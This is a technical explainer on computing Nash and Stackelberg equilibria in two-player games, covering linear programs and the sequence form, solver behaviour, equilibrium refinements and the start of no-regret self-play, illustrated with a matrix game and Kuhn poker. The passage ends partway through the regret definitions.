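# Computing Stackelberg and Nash equilibria in two-player games: linear programming, incremental strategy generation and no-regret self-play compared

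## Before choosing a method: the game, the equilibrium and the measure of error

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on what the others do. A two-player game specifies each player's choices and the payoff to each player for every combination of choices. Solving the game means finding a pair of strategies that neither player has reason to abandon (a Nash equilibrium) or, when one player must act in the open, the best strategy for that player to announce (a Stackelberg equilibrium). Many poker programs are designed to find Nash equilibria. Security agencies have used Stackelberg equilibria. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2011) describes software that randomizes police checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles International Airport, and a similar system that assigns US air marshals to flights.

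Three families of algorithms compute such solutions. The right choice for a game depends largely on features known before any solver runs, such as whether the players' interests are fully opposed and whether they move once or many times.

### Tables and trees

The simplest kind of game is a matrix game, or normal-form game. Each player chooses once, without seeing the other's choice, and a table gives the payoffs. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, so each cell needs only one number. In a general-sum game, the payoffs need not be opposed, so each cell holds two numbers. The running example is the following zero-sum game, which is small enough to check by hand. Each number is the amount the column player pays the row player.

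| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Row 2 | −2 | 1 | 2 |
| Row 3 | −3 | −2 | 0 |

Each row or column is a pure strategy. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure strategies, and its support is the set of pure strategies it plays with positive probability. A best response is a strategy that earns the most against a fixed strategy of the opponent. *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality* (von Stengel, 2022) explains that the payoff of a mixed strategy is a weighted average of the payoffs of its rows, so it never exceeds the payoff of the best single row. To find a best response in a matrix game, the row player therefore need only compute the expected payoff of each row and choose a row with the highest.

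Row 3 of the example is never a best response, because row 1 gives the row player a higher payoff in every column. Column 3 is never a best response either, because the column player loses less in column 2 whatever the row. An equilibrium of this game therefore has at most two rows and two columns in its support.

Most games of interest have several moves. An extensive-form game represents them as a tree in which each node belongs to a player or to chance, each branch is an action, and each leaf gives the payoffs. Hidden information is modeled with information sets, which are groups of nodes that the player to move cannot tell apart. Kroer (2022), in *Lecture Note 6*, gives a small poker game in which chance deals the first player an ace or a king and the second player must answer a raise without seeing the card. The second player's two nodes, one for each card, form a single information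 set, so the player must use the same strategy at both.

Tables and trees can represent the same games. *OpenSpiel* (2019), the paper that introduced a widely used software library of games, turns Rock-Paper-Scissors into a tree by having the first player write down a move and lay the paper face down before the second player chooses. Converting a tree into a table can produce a very large table, because a pure strategy has to name an action at every information set. A player with *d* information sets and *A* actions at each has *A* to the power *d* pure strategies, so ten information sets with three actions each give 59,049 rows.

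Perfect recall makes it possible to avoid this explosion. A player with perfect recall never forgets what they knew or did; formally, all nodes in an information set share the same history of that player's own information sets and actions. By Kuhn's theorem, such a player loses nothing by choosing a separate probability distribution over actions at each information set. Perfect recall also permits the sequence form, which describes a strategy in a length that grows only linearly with the tree. Without perfect recall, computing a Nash equilibrium in mixed strategies is NP-hard even in two-player zero-sum games, as Carminati, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation*. In practice, perfect recall fails when a single "player" stands for a team whose members hold different cards and cannot talk, as in bridge. The methods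 compared here assume perfect recall.

### Nash equilibrium, commitment and the minimax theorem

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies, each a best response to the other. In two-player zero-sum games, the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, implies that each player's equilibrium strategy also maximizes that player's worst-case expected payoff.

Suppose that the row player in the running example has to announce a single row. The column player picks the most damaging reply, so rows 1, 2 and 3 yield −1, −2 and −3, and the best announcement is row 1. If the column player has to announce a column instead, the row player's best replies are worth 3, 1 and 2, and the column player does best to announce column 2 and pay 1. With pure strategies, then, the order of moves matters: the row player gets −1 when exposed and 1 when the opponent is exposed. The theorem states that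 mixed strategies remove this difference entirely. Write *A* for the payoff matrix and *x* and *y* for mixed strategies of the row and column player. Then

max over *x* of min over *y* of *x*ᵀ*Ay* = min over *y* of max over *x* of *x*ᵀ*Ay* = *v*.

The number *v* is the value of the game. The left side is the most the row player can guarantee after revealing their probabilities, but not the row drawn from them. The middle is the least to which the column player can hold the row player after revealing their own probabilities in the same way. The left side cannot exceed the middle, since knowing the opponent's strategy never hurts. Equality is harder to prove, but von Stengel derives it in a few lines from the duality theorem of linear programming.

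A strategy that attains the maximum on the left is a maximin strategy for the row player, and one that attains the minimum in the middle is a minimax strategy for the column player. A pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum game exactly when it consists of one of each, as Conitzer (2016) explains in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*. All equilibria therefore have the same value, and their strategies are interchangeable, meaning that the row player's strategy from one equilibrium and the column player's strategy from any other also form an equilibrium. This is why a solver needs to find only one equilibrium.

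In a Stackelberg game, one player, the leader, publicly commits to a mixed strategy, and the other, the follower, observes that strategy and responds. A strong Stackelberg equilibrium is the leader's best commitment when the follower plays a best response and breaks ties in the leader's favour. In a zero-sum game, the follower's best response is the one that hurts the leader most, so the leader faces the maximin problem again and obtains *v*. Tie-breaking does not affect this value, because responses that are equally good for the follower are equally good for the leader. The Nash, minimax and commitment values are therefore equal. This equality depends on the freedom to randomize, as we saw when the leader announced a single row.

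Once interests are no longer opposed, these notions separate. The standard illustration is a game that both Conitzer and Korzhyk and colleagues use, with the row player's payoff first in each cell:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

With simultaneous moves, the row player prefers Up whatever the column player does, so the column player plays Left and the row player gets 1. If the row player instead leads by committing to Down, the column player responds with Right and the leader gets 2. Committing to play Down with probability 0.51 still makes Right the better reply and raises the leader's payoff to 2.49. As that probability falls toward 0.5, the payoff approaches 2.5.

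At that limit the follower is indifferent, so the result depends on the tie-breaking rule. If the follower chose Left, the leader would get 0.5 instead of 2.5. More generally, Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) proved in *Pure or Unstable* that if both players' payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, then with probability one the optimal commitment is unique and is either a pure strategy or a mixed one at which some other best response would leave the leader worse off. In almost all games the leader can still get as close as desired to the promised value by shifting the probabilities slightly, as with 0.51. But the closer the commitment is to the exact optimum, the smaller the mistake the follower has to make to spoil it. Anyone who plans to use a computed commitment against real opponents should know which side of the tie it lies on.

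A leader who commits to a strategy never does worse than in a Nash equilibrium, provided that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour. The leader can commit to its equilibrium strategy, and the follower's best response then gives the leader at least its equilibrium payoff. Von Stengel and Zamir's *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* extends the comparison to correlated equilibria, in which a mediator sends each player a private recommendation.

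In general-sum games, minimizing the opponent's payoff and maximizing one's own worst-case payoff can require different strategies. Korzhyk and colleagues construct a game with three targets and one guard in which the attacker values all targets equally, while the defender gains 1, 2 or 3 from catching the attacker at them. Minimizing the attacker's payoff requires equal coverage of the three targets, but maximizing the defender's worst-case payoff requires coverage of 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11. General-sum games may also have many Nash equilibria with different payoffs, and both players can do badly if they follow different ones, so finding an equilibrium guarantees much less than it does in a zero-sum game.

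### The Nash gap

Algorithms often stop before they reach an exact equilibrium, so a comparison between them needs a measure of how far they still have to go. The Nash gap is the sum of what the two players could gain by switching to best responses. In a zero-sum matrix game the payoff of the current pair cancels out of the sum, which leaves the form that *Projected Variational Quantum Extragradient for Zero-Sum Games* (2026) uses:

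gap(*x*, *y*) = max over *x*′ of *x*′ᵀ*Ay* − min over *y*′ of *x*ᵀ*Ay*′.

Suppose both players in the running example choose uniformly at random. Against the uniform column player, the row player earns an average of 4/3, 1/3 or −5/3 from rows 1, 2 and 3 respectively, so the best response is row 1, worth 4/3. Against the uniform row player, columns 1, 2 and 3 give the row player an average of −2/3, −2/3 and 4/3, so the column player's best response is column 1 or 2, which holds the row player to −2/3. The gap is 4/3 − (−2/3) = 2.

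The two best-response values are also lower and upper bounds on the value of the game, *v*, because no strategy can guarantee the row player more than *v* or hold the row player below it. Uniform play puts *v* between −2/3 and 4/3, and the pure announcements above put it between −1 and 1, so *v* lies between −2/3 and 1. If the gap is zero, the two bounds are equal and the strategies form an exact equilibrium. Anyone can check this with two best-response computations, without trusting the solver.

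Papers measure error in different ways, so the same strategies can have different published errors. Under the uniform pair, the row player's expected payoff is 0, so the row player could gain 4/3 by deviating alone, and the column player could gain 2/3. The sum of these gains, 2, is the Nash gap, which many papers call NashConv. Exploitability, as *OpenSpiel* defines it, is half the sum, or 1. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, interpret this as the expected winnings of a worst-case opponent who plays each side half the time in a zero-sum game. The larger gain, 4/3, is the smallest ε for which the pair is an ε-Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain more than ε by deviating alone.

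No fixed factor converts the largest gain into the sum or half-sum of the players' gains. *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games* (Li and Huang, 2026), which uses "gap" only for the largest gain, gives a two-player zero-sum example in which a change of strategy moves the players' possible gains from 1 and 1 to 0 and 2. The largest gain doubles, while the sum and half-sum stay the same. All these measures are in units of payoff, so a gap of 2 is large in a game whose payoffs run from −3 to 3 but small in a game played for thousands of chips.

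The error of a commitment is how far the leader's payoff falls short of the best payoff attainable by commitment. The Nash gap does not measure this. In the two-by-two game above, the optimal commitment paired with Right is an exact strong Stackelberg equilibrium, yet its Nash gap is 0.5 because the leader could gain that much by secretly switching to Up.

### Three families of algorithms

Methods in the first family express the whole game as an optimization problem and solve it with a general-purpose solver. For zero-sum games, this problem is a linear program. The unknowns are probabilities, the constraints are linear inequalities that cover every possible reply of the opponent, and the objective is the payoff that the player can guarantee. Some commitment problems need a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), which requires certain variables to be whole numbers and is in general much harder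 to solve. These methods give an exact solution, up to the solver's numerical tolerance, but the whole game has to fit in memory. In *Sparsified Linear Programming for Zero-Sum Equilibrium Finding*, Zhang and Sandholm (2020) identify memory as the obstacle that had kept linear programming from being used on large game trees.

Incremental strategy generation starts from a small part of the game. Its best-known form, double oracle, solves a restricted game made of a few strategies for each player, computes each player's best response from the full game, adds these responses and repeats. When neither best response improves on the restricted solution, that solution is an equilibrium of the full game. Bošanský (2014), in *Iterative Algorithms for Solving Finite Sequential Zero-Sum Games*, explains that the method is appealing because an equilibrium often needs only a small fraction of the strategies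 and a best response is usually far easier to compute than an equilibrium. Neither property is guaranteed, and in the worst case the algorithm adds every strategy.

In no-regret self-play, two learning rules play each other repeatedly, and each shifts its play towards actions that would have done better so far, without solving an optimization problem over the whole game. Regret is how much more a player would have earned with the best fixed strategy in hindsight. Carminati and colleagues show that in a zero-sum game, the Nash gap of the two players' average strategies equals the sum of their regrets divided by the number of rounds. The gap therefore goes to zero if both regrets grow more slowly than the number of rounds. This guarantee applies only to the average strategies, and the strategies of the latest round may keep cycling. For game trees the standard method is counterfactual regret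 minimization (CFR), which runs a separate regret-minimizing rule at every information set.

### Questions to ask of a game

Five questions about the game and the purpose of the computation narrow the choice.

1. Is the game zero-sum? If so, *Deterministic Stackelberg Strategies in Robotaxi Assignment Games* (2026) notes, a single linear program yields both the optimal commitment and an equilibrium strategy. If not, the user first has to decide between a Nash equilibrium and a commitment, because the answers differ and so does the difficulty of finding them: in a one-shot game a handful of linear programs gives the best commitment, while complexity theorists class the search for a Nash equilibrium as hard.

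2. Do the players move once or in sequence? A sequential game calls for a method that works on the tree, since conversion to a table multiplies the strategies exponentially. It is also worth confirming perfect recall here, particularly if somebody has simplified the game by merging situations that a player could in fact distinguish.

3. Does the game fit in memory, and in which form? A payoff table, a tree and a program that merely generates legal moves make very different demands. Bošanský puts the number of states in no-limit Texas hold'em above 10 to the power 70, against about 10 to the power 18 with limited bets. No computer can store the larger game explicitly.

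4. How exact must the answer be? A program that has seconds to choose a move needs a reasonable strategy quickly. A security service that computes a patrol schedule once and uses it daily can wait, and may want the value exactly or to within an error such as 0.00001. The requirement should state the error measure and the scale of the payoffs along with the number.

5. Is a best response cheap? Double oracle computes best responses in every round, and every method needs them to measure its own Nash gap. Rudolph and colleagues released code that computes exact exploitability in under two minutes on ordinary hardware for five games, including versions of Liar's Dice and of tic-tac-toe with hidden moves, that have millions of information sets. Where no such computation is feasible, researchers train an opponent to exploit the fixed strategy, as *NashPG* (2025) does for its larger games. A trained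 opponent can gain at most as much as a true best response, so apart from sampling noise the error it reveals is a lower bound, and a weak opponent makes a poor strategy look nearly optimal.

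## Solving a zero-sum game as one linear program

An equilibrium strategy in a zero-sum game maximizes the player's worst-case expected payoff. This worst case is the minimum of the expected payoffs against each of the opponent's possible replies, and a minimum is not a linear function. The linear program therefore adds a variable, *v*, and requires the player's expected payoff against each reply to be at least *v*. The largest *v* that satisfies these constraints is the highest worst-case payoff the player can guarantee.

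### The program for a matrix game

In the running example, the row player chooses probabilities *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃ that are nonnegative and add up to 1. The program maximizes *v* subject to one constraint per column:

| Column player's reply | Constraint |
|---|---|
| Column 1 | 3*x*₁ − 2*x*₂ − 3*x*₃ ≥ *v* |
| Column 2 | −*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 2*x*₃ ≥ *v* |
| Column 3 | 2*x*₁ + 2*x*₂ ≥ *v* |

Mixed replies need no separate constraints, because none leaves the row player with a lower payoff than the worst single column does. The program for a game with *m* rows and *n* columns therefore has *m* + 1 unknowns, *n* inequalities and one equation. The unknown *v* must be allowed to take negative values. Many solvers assume by default that unknowns are nonnegative, which makes a game with a negative value appear to have no solution.

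This program is small enough to solve by hand. Row 1 dominates row 3, so *x*₃ = 0 and *x*₂ = 1 − *x*₁. The first two constraints become 5*x*₁ − 2 ≥ *v* and 1 − 2*x*₁ ≥ *v*. The left side of the first rises with *x*₁ and that of the second falls, so the smaller of the two is largest where they are equal, at *x*₁ = 3/7. The third constraint also holds there, since its left side is 2. The optimal strategy is therefore (3/7, 4/7, 0), and the value is 1/7.

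Duality supplies the proof that no row strategy does better, and the column player's strategy comes with it. Multiply the constraint for column 1 by 2/7 and the constraint for column 2 by 5/7, then add them:

*x*₁/7 + *x*₂/7 − 16*x*₃/7 ≥ *v*.

The probabilities add up to 1, so the left side is at most 1/7, and *v* cannot exceed 1/7 whatever the row player does. The multipliers are nonnegative and add up to 1, so they form the mixed strategy (2/7, 5/7, 0) for the column player. The coefficients 1/7, 1/7 and −16/7 are the payoffs of the three rows against that strategy.

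The dual program finds the multipliers that give the lowest such bound. It minimizes a number *w* such that no row earns more than *w* against the column player's probabilities. By the duality theorem, both programs have the same optimal value. Solvers also compute the multipliers and report them as dual values or shadow prices, so one run gives both players' strategies. Sign conventions differ between solvers, but a quick computation of the Nash gap will expose a sign error.

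### The sequence form of a game tree

For games with perfect recall, Koller, Megiddo and von Stengel found a linear program that works on the game tree and avoids the exponentially large table. Miltersen and Sørensen start from this program in *Computing sequential equilibria for two-player games*. Kuhn poker, the running example in lecture notes from MIT, is a convenient game for constructing the program.

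The deck has a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts one chip in the pot and receives one card. Player 1 either checks or bets one more chip. After a bet, player 2 folds or calls. After a check, player 2 either checks, which ends the betting, or bets, and then player 1 folds or calls. If nobody folds, the higher card wins the pot.

A sequence lists the actions that one player has taken between the root and some point in the tree. With the jack, player 1 has four sequences: bet, check, check then fold, and check then call. The three cards give 12 sequences, and the empty sequence brings the total to 13. Player 2 has two actions at each of six information sets, which also gives 13 sequences with the empty one. By contrast, a player with two actions at each of six information sets has 2⁶ = 64 pure strategies.

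**Realization plans.** A realization plan *x* assigns each of player 1's sequences a weight, which is the product of player 1's own probabilities along it. The empty sequence has weight 1. At every information set, the weights of the available continuations add up to the weight of the sequence that leads there. For the jack this means

*x*(check) + *x*(bet) = 1 and *x*(check, fold) + *x*(check, call) = *x*(check).

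These flow constraints are linear and can be written as *Bx* = *b*, where *b* has a 1 in its first position and zeros elsewhere. Player 2's plan *y* satisfies *Cy* = *c* in the same way. Ordinary probabilities can be recovered by division. For example, player 1 calls with the jack with probability *x*(check, call)/*x*(check), provided that the denominator is positive. Perfect recall is essential here because it ensures that exactly one of the player's own sequences leads to each information set.

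The probability of reaching a leaf is the product of the chance probabilities on its path, player 1's weight and player 2's weight. The matrix *A* has a row for each of player 1's sequences and a column for each of player 2's. Its entry for a pair of sequences is the sum, over the leaves where both end, of the chance probability times the payoff to player 1. For example, if player 1 has the jack and player 2 has the king, player 1 loses two chips after a bet and a call. This deal has probability 1/6, so the entry for those two sequences is −1/3. The expected payoff of the game is *x*ᵀ*Ay*, which is linear in *x* when *y* is fixed. It would not be linear in player 1's action probabilities, because a path can contain several of them multiplied together.

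**Dualizing the opponent's problem.** For a fixed *x*, player 2 minimizes *x*ᵀ*Ay* subject to *Cy* = *c* and *y* ≥ 0, which is a linear program. Its dual maximizes *c*ᵀ*z* subject to *C*ᵀ*z* ≤ *A*ᵀ*x*. Replacing the inner minimization with this maximization leaves a single program:

maximize *c*ᵀ*z* over *x* ≥ 0 and *z*, subject to *Bx* = *b* and *C*ᵀ*z* ≤ *A*ᵀ*x*.

Čermák, Bošanský and Lisý, in *Practical Performance of Refinements of Nash Equilibria in Extensive-Form Zero-Sum Games*, use the same program in different notation. The vector *z* has one entry for each of player 2's information sets and one for the root. At an optimum, if an information set affects the result, its entry is the amount that player 2's best play from there contributes to player 1's expected payoff. Each inequality limits an entry to at most what one action at that information set yields, which is the payoffs at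 the leaves that follow directly plus the entries of player 2's next information sets. Together, the inequalities compute player 2's best response backwards from the end of the tree. In a matrix game, player 2 has only one information set, and its entry is the earlier unknown *v*.

For Kuhn poker, the program has 20 unknowns, 7 equations and 13 inequalities. The game has 30 leaves (six deals, each with five ways for the betting to end), so *A* has 30 nonzero entries out of 169. The table of pure strategies, by comparison, has 4,096 cells.

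The value is −1/18, and two strategies are enough to verify it. Player 1's strategy is to always check at first, then respond to a bet by folding the jack, calling with the king, and calling with the queen one time in three. Player 2 can respond separately for each card. The entries below are contributions to player 1's expected payoff, in eighteenths of a chip.

| Player 2's card | If player 2 checks | If player 2 bets | Player 2's better choice |
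|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Queen | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| King | −6 | −7 | −7 |

The last column adds up to −1, so player 1 can guarantee −1/18. To show that player 1 can't guarantee more, suppose player 2 always bets or calls with the king. With the queen, player 2 checks after a check and calls a bet one time in three. With the jack, player 2 folds to a bet and bluffs after a check one time in three. Player 1's best replies then contribute −6, −2 and 7 eighteenths with the jack, queen and king, which again total −1/18. Player 1 therefore loses an average of one chip every 18 hands as a result of acting first.

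### What the program costs

The sequence form grows only in proportion to the tree (von Stengel, van den Elzen and Talman, 2000, *Computing Normal Form Perfect Equilibria for Extensive Two-Person Games*), but its parts grow at different rates. The unknowns and constraints grow with the number of actions and information sets, while the nonzero entries of *A* grow with the number of leaves. Games with hidden cards have far more leaves than sequences. In Texas hold'em, each player holds one of 1,326 two-card hands. A single line of betting that ends in a fold before any shared card appears has 1,624,350 leaves, one for each compatible pair of hands, but the players' last actions along it account for only 2,652 sequences.

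A sparse matrix format stores only the nonzeros, usually with 8 bytes for each number and 4 to 8 for its position. A billion nonzeros therefore take 12 to 16 gigabytes before the solver starts. Solvers that factorize matrices need more, because the factors of a sparse matrix usually contain nonzeros where the original had none, so memory usually becomes the limit before running time does. In games with the right structure, factoring the payoff matrix into sparser matrices can reduce the memory needed.

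### What the solver does with it

The same program can go to three quite different kinds of solver, and they do not return the same thing.

George Dantzig devised the simplex method for planning problems of the US Air Force. The points that satisfy all constraints form a polyhedron. The method moves along its edges from corner to corner, never making the objective worse, and stops when no edge leads to an improvement. At each step it solves small linear systems with a factorized part of the constraint matrix. In Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Discover the Optimal Way to Optimize* (2025), the mathematician Sophie Huiberts says of its eight decades of use: "It has always run fast, and nobody's seen it not be fast."

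The simplex method returns a corner of the feasible region, and strategies at corners have small supports. In a matrix game, the row player's strategy at a corner never uses more rows than the game has columns. Simplex can also restart from its last corner after a small change to the program, which suits methods that repeatedly add a few strategies and solve again.

A barrier or interior-point solver stays away from the boundary by adding a penalty that grows without limit as any nonnegative unknown approaches zero. It then weakens the penalty step by step, following the resulting path to the optimum. This typically takes only tens of steps, but each requires a new factorization of a large system. If the game has several optimal strategies, the solver returns a point between them rather than at a corner. Many solvers can then move this point to a corner in a further stage called crossover.

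The difference shows up in Kuhn poker, where player 1's optimal strategies form a line segment. For any α from 0 to 1/3, player 1 bets the jack with probability α, bets the king with probability 3α, and calls with the queen with probability α + 1/3. The rest of the strategy is the same for every α. Simplex returns α = 0 or α = 1/3, so player 1 either never bets or always bets the king. A barrier solver without crossover returns a value in between. All of these strategies guarantee player 1 an expected payoff of at least −1/18, but they can earn different amounts against a weak opponent.

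First-order solvers do without factorization altogether. The best-known method for linear programs is primal-dual hybrid gradient (PDHG), which Sul, Oshin and Theodorou (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning to Accelerate Primal-Dual Hybrid Gradient for Linear Programming*, describe in detail. It keeps a current guess for the unknowns and another for the dual values, and alternates between them:

1. Move the unknowns a short way in the direction that improves the objective at the current dual values, and cut them back to their bounds.
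2. Extrapolate by taking twice the new unknowns minus the old ones.
3. Raise the dual values of constraints that the extrapolated point violates and lower those of constraints with room to spare, keeping the dual values of inequalities nonnegative.

Each round requires two multiplications of the constraint matrix by a vector, which graphics processors (GPUs) do quickly, and little memory beyond the matrix and a few vectors. The procedure resembles a game, since one vector minimizes and the other maximizes the same function. Reaching high accuracy can take many rounds, so practical solvers speed up the method by averaging, adjusting the balance between the two step sizes, and restarting from a good point when progress slows. With suitable restart rules, the error shrinks by a constant factor over each fixed number of rounds, but the convergence guarantees do not cover the full combination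 of heuristics in current solvers.

That mixture can be tuned further. Sul and colleagues trained a policy to choose the step sizes, acceleration and restarts, and compared it with MPAX, an existing PDHG solver. Across six families of linear programs, it needed 1.9 to 5.6 times fewer iterations. It ran up to 16.0 times faster on random programs with 300,000 variables and up to 3.7 times faster on transport problems with 10.24 million. They trained a separate policy for each family, so these results are a poor guide to the speedup on a poker or pursuit game. Training a policy might still be worthwhile for someone who solves thousands of games of the same shape.

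PDHG returns an approximate pair. It stops when the constraint violations and the difference between the two objectives are small relative to the scale of the program. This tolerance is not the Nash gap, and the weights may also violate the flow constraints slightly. To measure the gap, the user should first repair the weights, for example by converting those at each information set into probabilities that add up to 1, and then compute best responses to the repaired strategies. The same check is sensible after simplex or barrier, because their floating-point answers are also accurate only to within a tolerance.

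### The linear programming results of November 2026

In theory, the number of arithmetic steps needed to solve a linear program used to depend on the number of digits in its data. The ellipsoid method and later interior-point methods solve any linear program in polynomial time, but their bounds grow with the number of digits. A strongly polynomial algorithm's bound depends only on the numbers of unknowns and constraints. As late as October 2026, *Solving Classes of Linear Programs with Strongly Polynomial Straight Line Complexity* (2026) described the existence of such an algorithm for linear programming as an outstanding open question.

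On November 24, 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated answer to the ninth problem on Stephen Smale's list of great open problems in mathematics. *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* (Faisal, 2026) describes a 58-page companion paper that gives a deterministic, strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, and reports that OpenAI formalized the paper's key claims in the proof checker Lean.

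A zero-sum game with perfect recall can be written as a linear program about the size of its tree, so such games now have a strongly polynomial algorithm too. Many already had one, because Éva Tardos's 1986 algorithm is strongly polynomial whenever the entries of the constraint matrix, which include the game's payoffs, are small integers. This covers matrix games whose only payoffs are win, lose or draw. The new theorem matters for payoffs with many digits, which arise easily in trees because each entry contains a product of chance probabilities. The guarantee does not extend to barrier solvers, because earlier work had constructed families of linear programs on which no path-following method is strongly polynomial.

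The same release disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which says that any two corners of a polyhedron in dimension *d* with *n* facets are connected by a path whose number of edges is bounded by a polynomial in *n* and *d*. Warren Hirsch's original 1957 conjecture set the limit at *n* − *d* edges, and Francisco Santos refuted it in 2010 with a polyhedron that needs 1.05 times as many. A simplex method that visits only exact corners must follow edges, so no rule for choosing the next edge can make it polynomial in the worst case.

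That does not make simplex a worse choice for games. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts considers the practical relevance limited, because the smallest polytope in the construction has dimension 10 to the power 10¹⁹ and real simplex codes do not stick to exact corners. They use floating-point tricks and slightly perturb the constraint limits. Huiberts and collaborators had already proved that simplex methods with such perturbations run in polynomial time. Now that the conjecture has been refuted, perturbation provably improves the worst case.

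Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, lists a polynomial-time algorithm for optimal strategies in zero-sum stochastic games with perfect information. Play in these games moves among a set of states, partly by chance, and may return to the same state indefinitely, so the description of a game can be much smaller than any tree of its possible histories. The algorithm does not apply to games with hidden cards or hidden moves.

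As of early December 2026, the strongly polynomial algorithm has had no known measured effect on solver speed, for games or for other linear programs. It is not known whether the algorithm would be competitive with existing solvers on any program of practical size.

### Equilibria that play badly after a mistake

An exact solution guarantees only the value of the game. Čermák and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small tree in which the payoffs shown are player 1's. Action *b* ends the game with payoff 0. After action *c*, player 2 chooses between 0 and 1. After action *a*, player 2 chooses between −1 and −2. The value is 0, and player 1 can secure it with *b* or *c*. The linear program can return either, but *c* is better in practice because player 2 might choose 1 by mistake. The program can also return either choice for player 2 after *a*, because both are enough to deter player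 1, but −2 is better for player 2 if player 1 plays *a* by mistake.

The loss can be large. In Guess-the-Ace, a game by Miltersen and Sørensen, the dealer may quit or offer player 2 $1,000 for guessing correctly whether the ace of spades is on top of the deck. The dealer should quit, so player 2 can plan to guess that the ace is on top and still have an equilibrium strategy. If the dealer offers the bet by mistake, that guess wins one time in 52, while guessing that it isn't wins 51 times in 52.

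Refinements are stricter definitions of equilibrium that exclude some or all of this behaviour. The easiest to compute is the undominated equilibrium, which excludes any strategy if another does at least as well against every opponent and better against some. Computing it takes two linear programs. The first is the usual one and gives the value *v*₀. The second keeps all the constraints, adds *c*ᵀ*z* = *v*₀ to keep the result an equilibrium strategy, and maximizes the payoff against an opponent who plays every action with positive probability, for example uniformly at random. In floating-point arithmetic it is safer to require *c*ᵀ*z* to be at least *v*₀ minus a small tolerance. Anyone with a model of the actual opponent can use it in the second objective instead.

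Undominated strategies can still be odd. The course notes *Computational Game Solving* (2021) describe a version of Guess-the-Ace in which the dealer may pay the $1,000 even after a wrong guess. Guessing "ace" is then undominated, because it would be the better guess against a dealer who pays for a wrong guess only if that guess was "ace". The two-program method with a uniform opponent still avoids guessing "ace", because a random dealer is equally likely to pay after either wrong guess.

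Stronger refinements require sensible play everywhere in the tree. A sequential equilibrium makes each action optimal given consistent beliefs about how play reached that point. A quasi-perfect equilibrium also accounts for the opponent's future mistakes. *Computing a quasi-perfect equilibrium of a two-player game* (Miltersen and Sørensen, 2007) gives a program that forces every sequence to have at least a tiny weight, expressed in powers of a symbol ε, and takes the limit as ε goes to zero. A numerical value of ε may have to be too small for floating-point arithmetic, so the computation needs either unlimited precision or a simplex code that handles ε symbolically.

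A proper equilibrium also requires that mistakes that lose more payoff be much less likely than those that lose less. *Computing Proper Equilibria of Zero-Sum Games*, by Miltersen and Sørensen, finds one for matrix games by solving a series of linear programs, whose number grows linearly with the number of pure strategies. For game trees, *Fast algorithms for finding proper strategies in game trees* (Miltersen and Sørensen, 2007) uses a sequence of linear programs to compute a normal-form proper equilibrium, which applies the requirement to mistakes in complete plans. This method runs in polynomial time, but each program uses the values of the earlier ones, and Čermák and colleagues found that rounding errors build up in larger games.

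Their experiments suggest that the second linear program is enough for most purposes and that computing stronger refinements rarely helps. They tested equilibrium strategies in Leduc hold'em (a six-card poker game), a four-card version of the bidding game Goofspiel, and small random games. The opponents were half-finished strategies from CFR and from Monte Carlo tree search, and a model of human error in which less harmful mistakes are more common. For each opponent they also computed the best and worst equilibrium strategies, which bound what any refinement could achieve. The plain linear program did worse than the refinements in poker, and by a smaller margin in the random games. The refinements were nearly equal and usually close to the best possible. In poker they differed by at most 0.03 chips, and in that case the undominated strategy was ahead because the opponent played almost at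 random. The games were small because numerical problems prevented the stronger refinements from being computed in larger ones, but the undominated strategy also did well in somewhat larger versions.

*Polynomial-Time Computation of Extensive-Form Proper Equilibria in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Ganzfried, November 2026) shows how to compute a further refinement in polynomial time. The refinement treats each information set as a separate decision maker and compares its actions with all other behaviour fixed, including the same player's later mistakes. If one action earns strictly less than another, its probability may be at most ε times as large. With three actions in strict order, the probabilities are proportional to 1, ε and ε². The order is not known in advance, so the algorithm allows every permutation of these weights and every mixture of permutations. With *m* actions there are *m*!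 permutations, but *m*² auxiliary unknowns are enough to describe all the mixtures. A solution of the resulting zero-sum problem has the required ordering at every information set.

The remaining difficulty is taking the limit as ε goes to zero, because the ratio that defines an action's probability becomes 0/0 where a player's own weights vanish. Ganzfried solves the system exactly at one very small ε, proves that the same set of basic unknowns remains valid for every smaller positive ε, and writes the weights as ratios of polynomials in ε. The lowest powers of ε then determine the limiting probabilities. ChatGPT played a substantial role in developing the theorem and its proof.

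The stricter definition does not always lead to better play. In one of Ganzfried's examples, a player can leave the game with a payoff of 1, or stay and then choose between payoffs of 1 and 0. An extensive-form proper equilibrium requires leaving, because a player who stays might choose 0 by mistake, whereas a normal-form proper equilibrium permits staying. Ganzfried does not argue that guarding against one's own mistakes is generally better.

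The method is also not ready for use on large trees. For Kuhn poker, its formula for a safe ε gives a number below 10⁻³⁵⁰, which is too small for double-precision arithmetic to represent. Exact fractions can represent it, but they get longer as the game grows, and Ganzfried leaves an efficient implementation to future work.

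## Solving a zero-sum game by no-regret self-play

A linear program uses every payoff of the game at once. In self-play, each player needs only the expected payoff of each action against the opponent's current strategy, and applies a simple rule to those payoffs to get their next strategy.

### From small regret to a small Nash gap

Let *u*(*x*, *y*) = *x*ᵀ*Ay* be the row player's expected payoff, and let *x*(*t*) and *y*(*t*) be the strategies in round *t*. After *T* rounds, the two players' regrets are

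row regret = max over *x*′ of Σ *u*(*x*′, *y*(*t*)) − Σ *u*(*x*(*t*), *y*(*t*))

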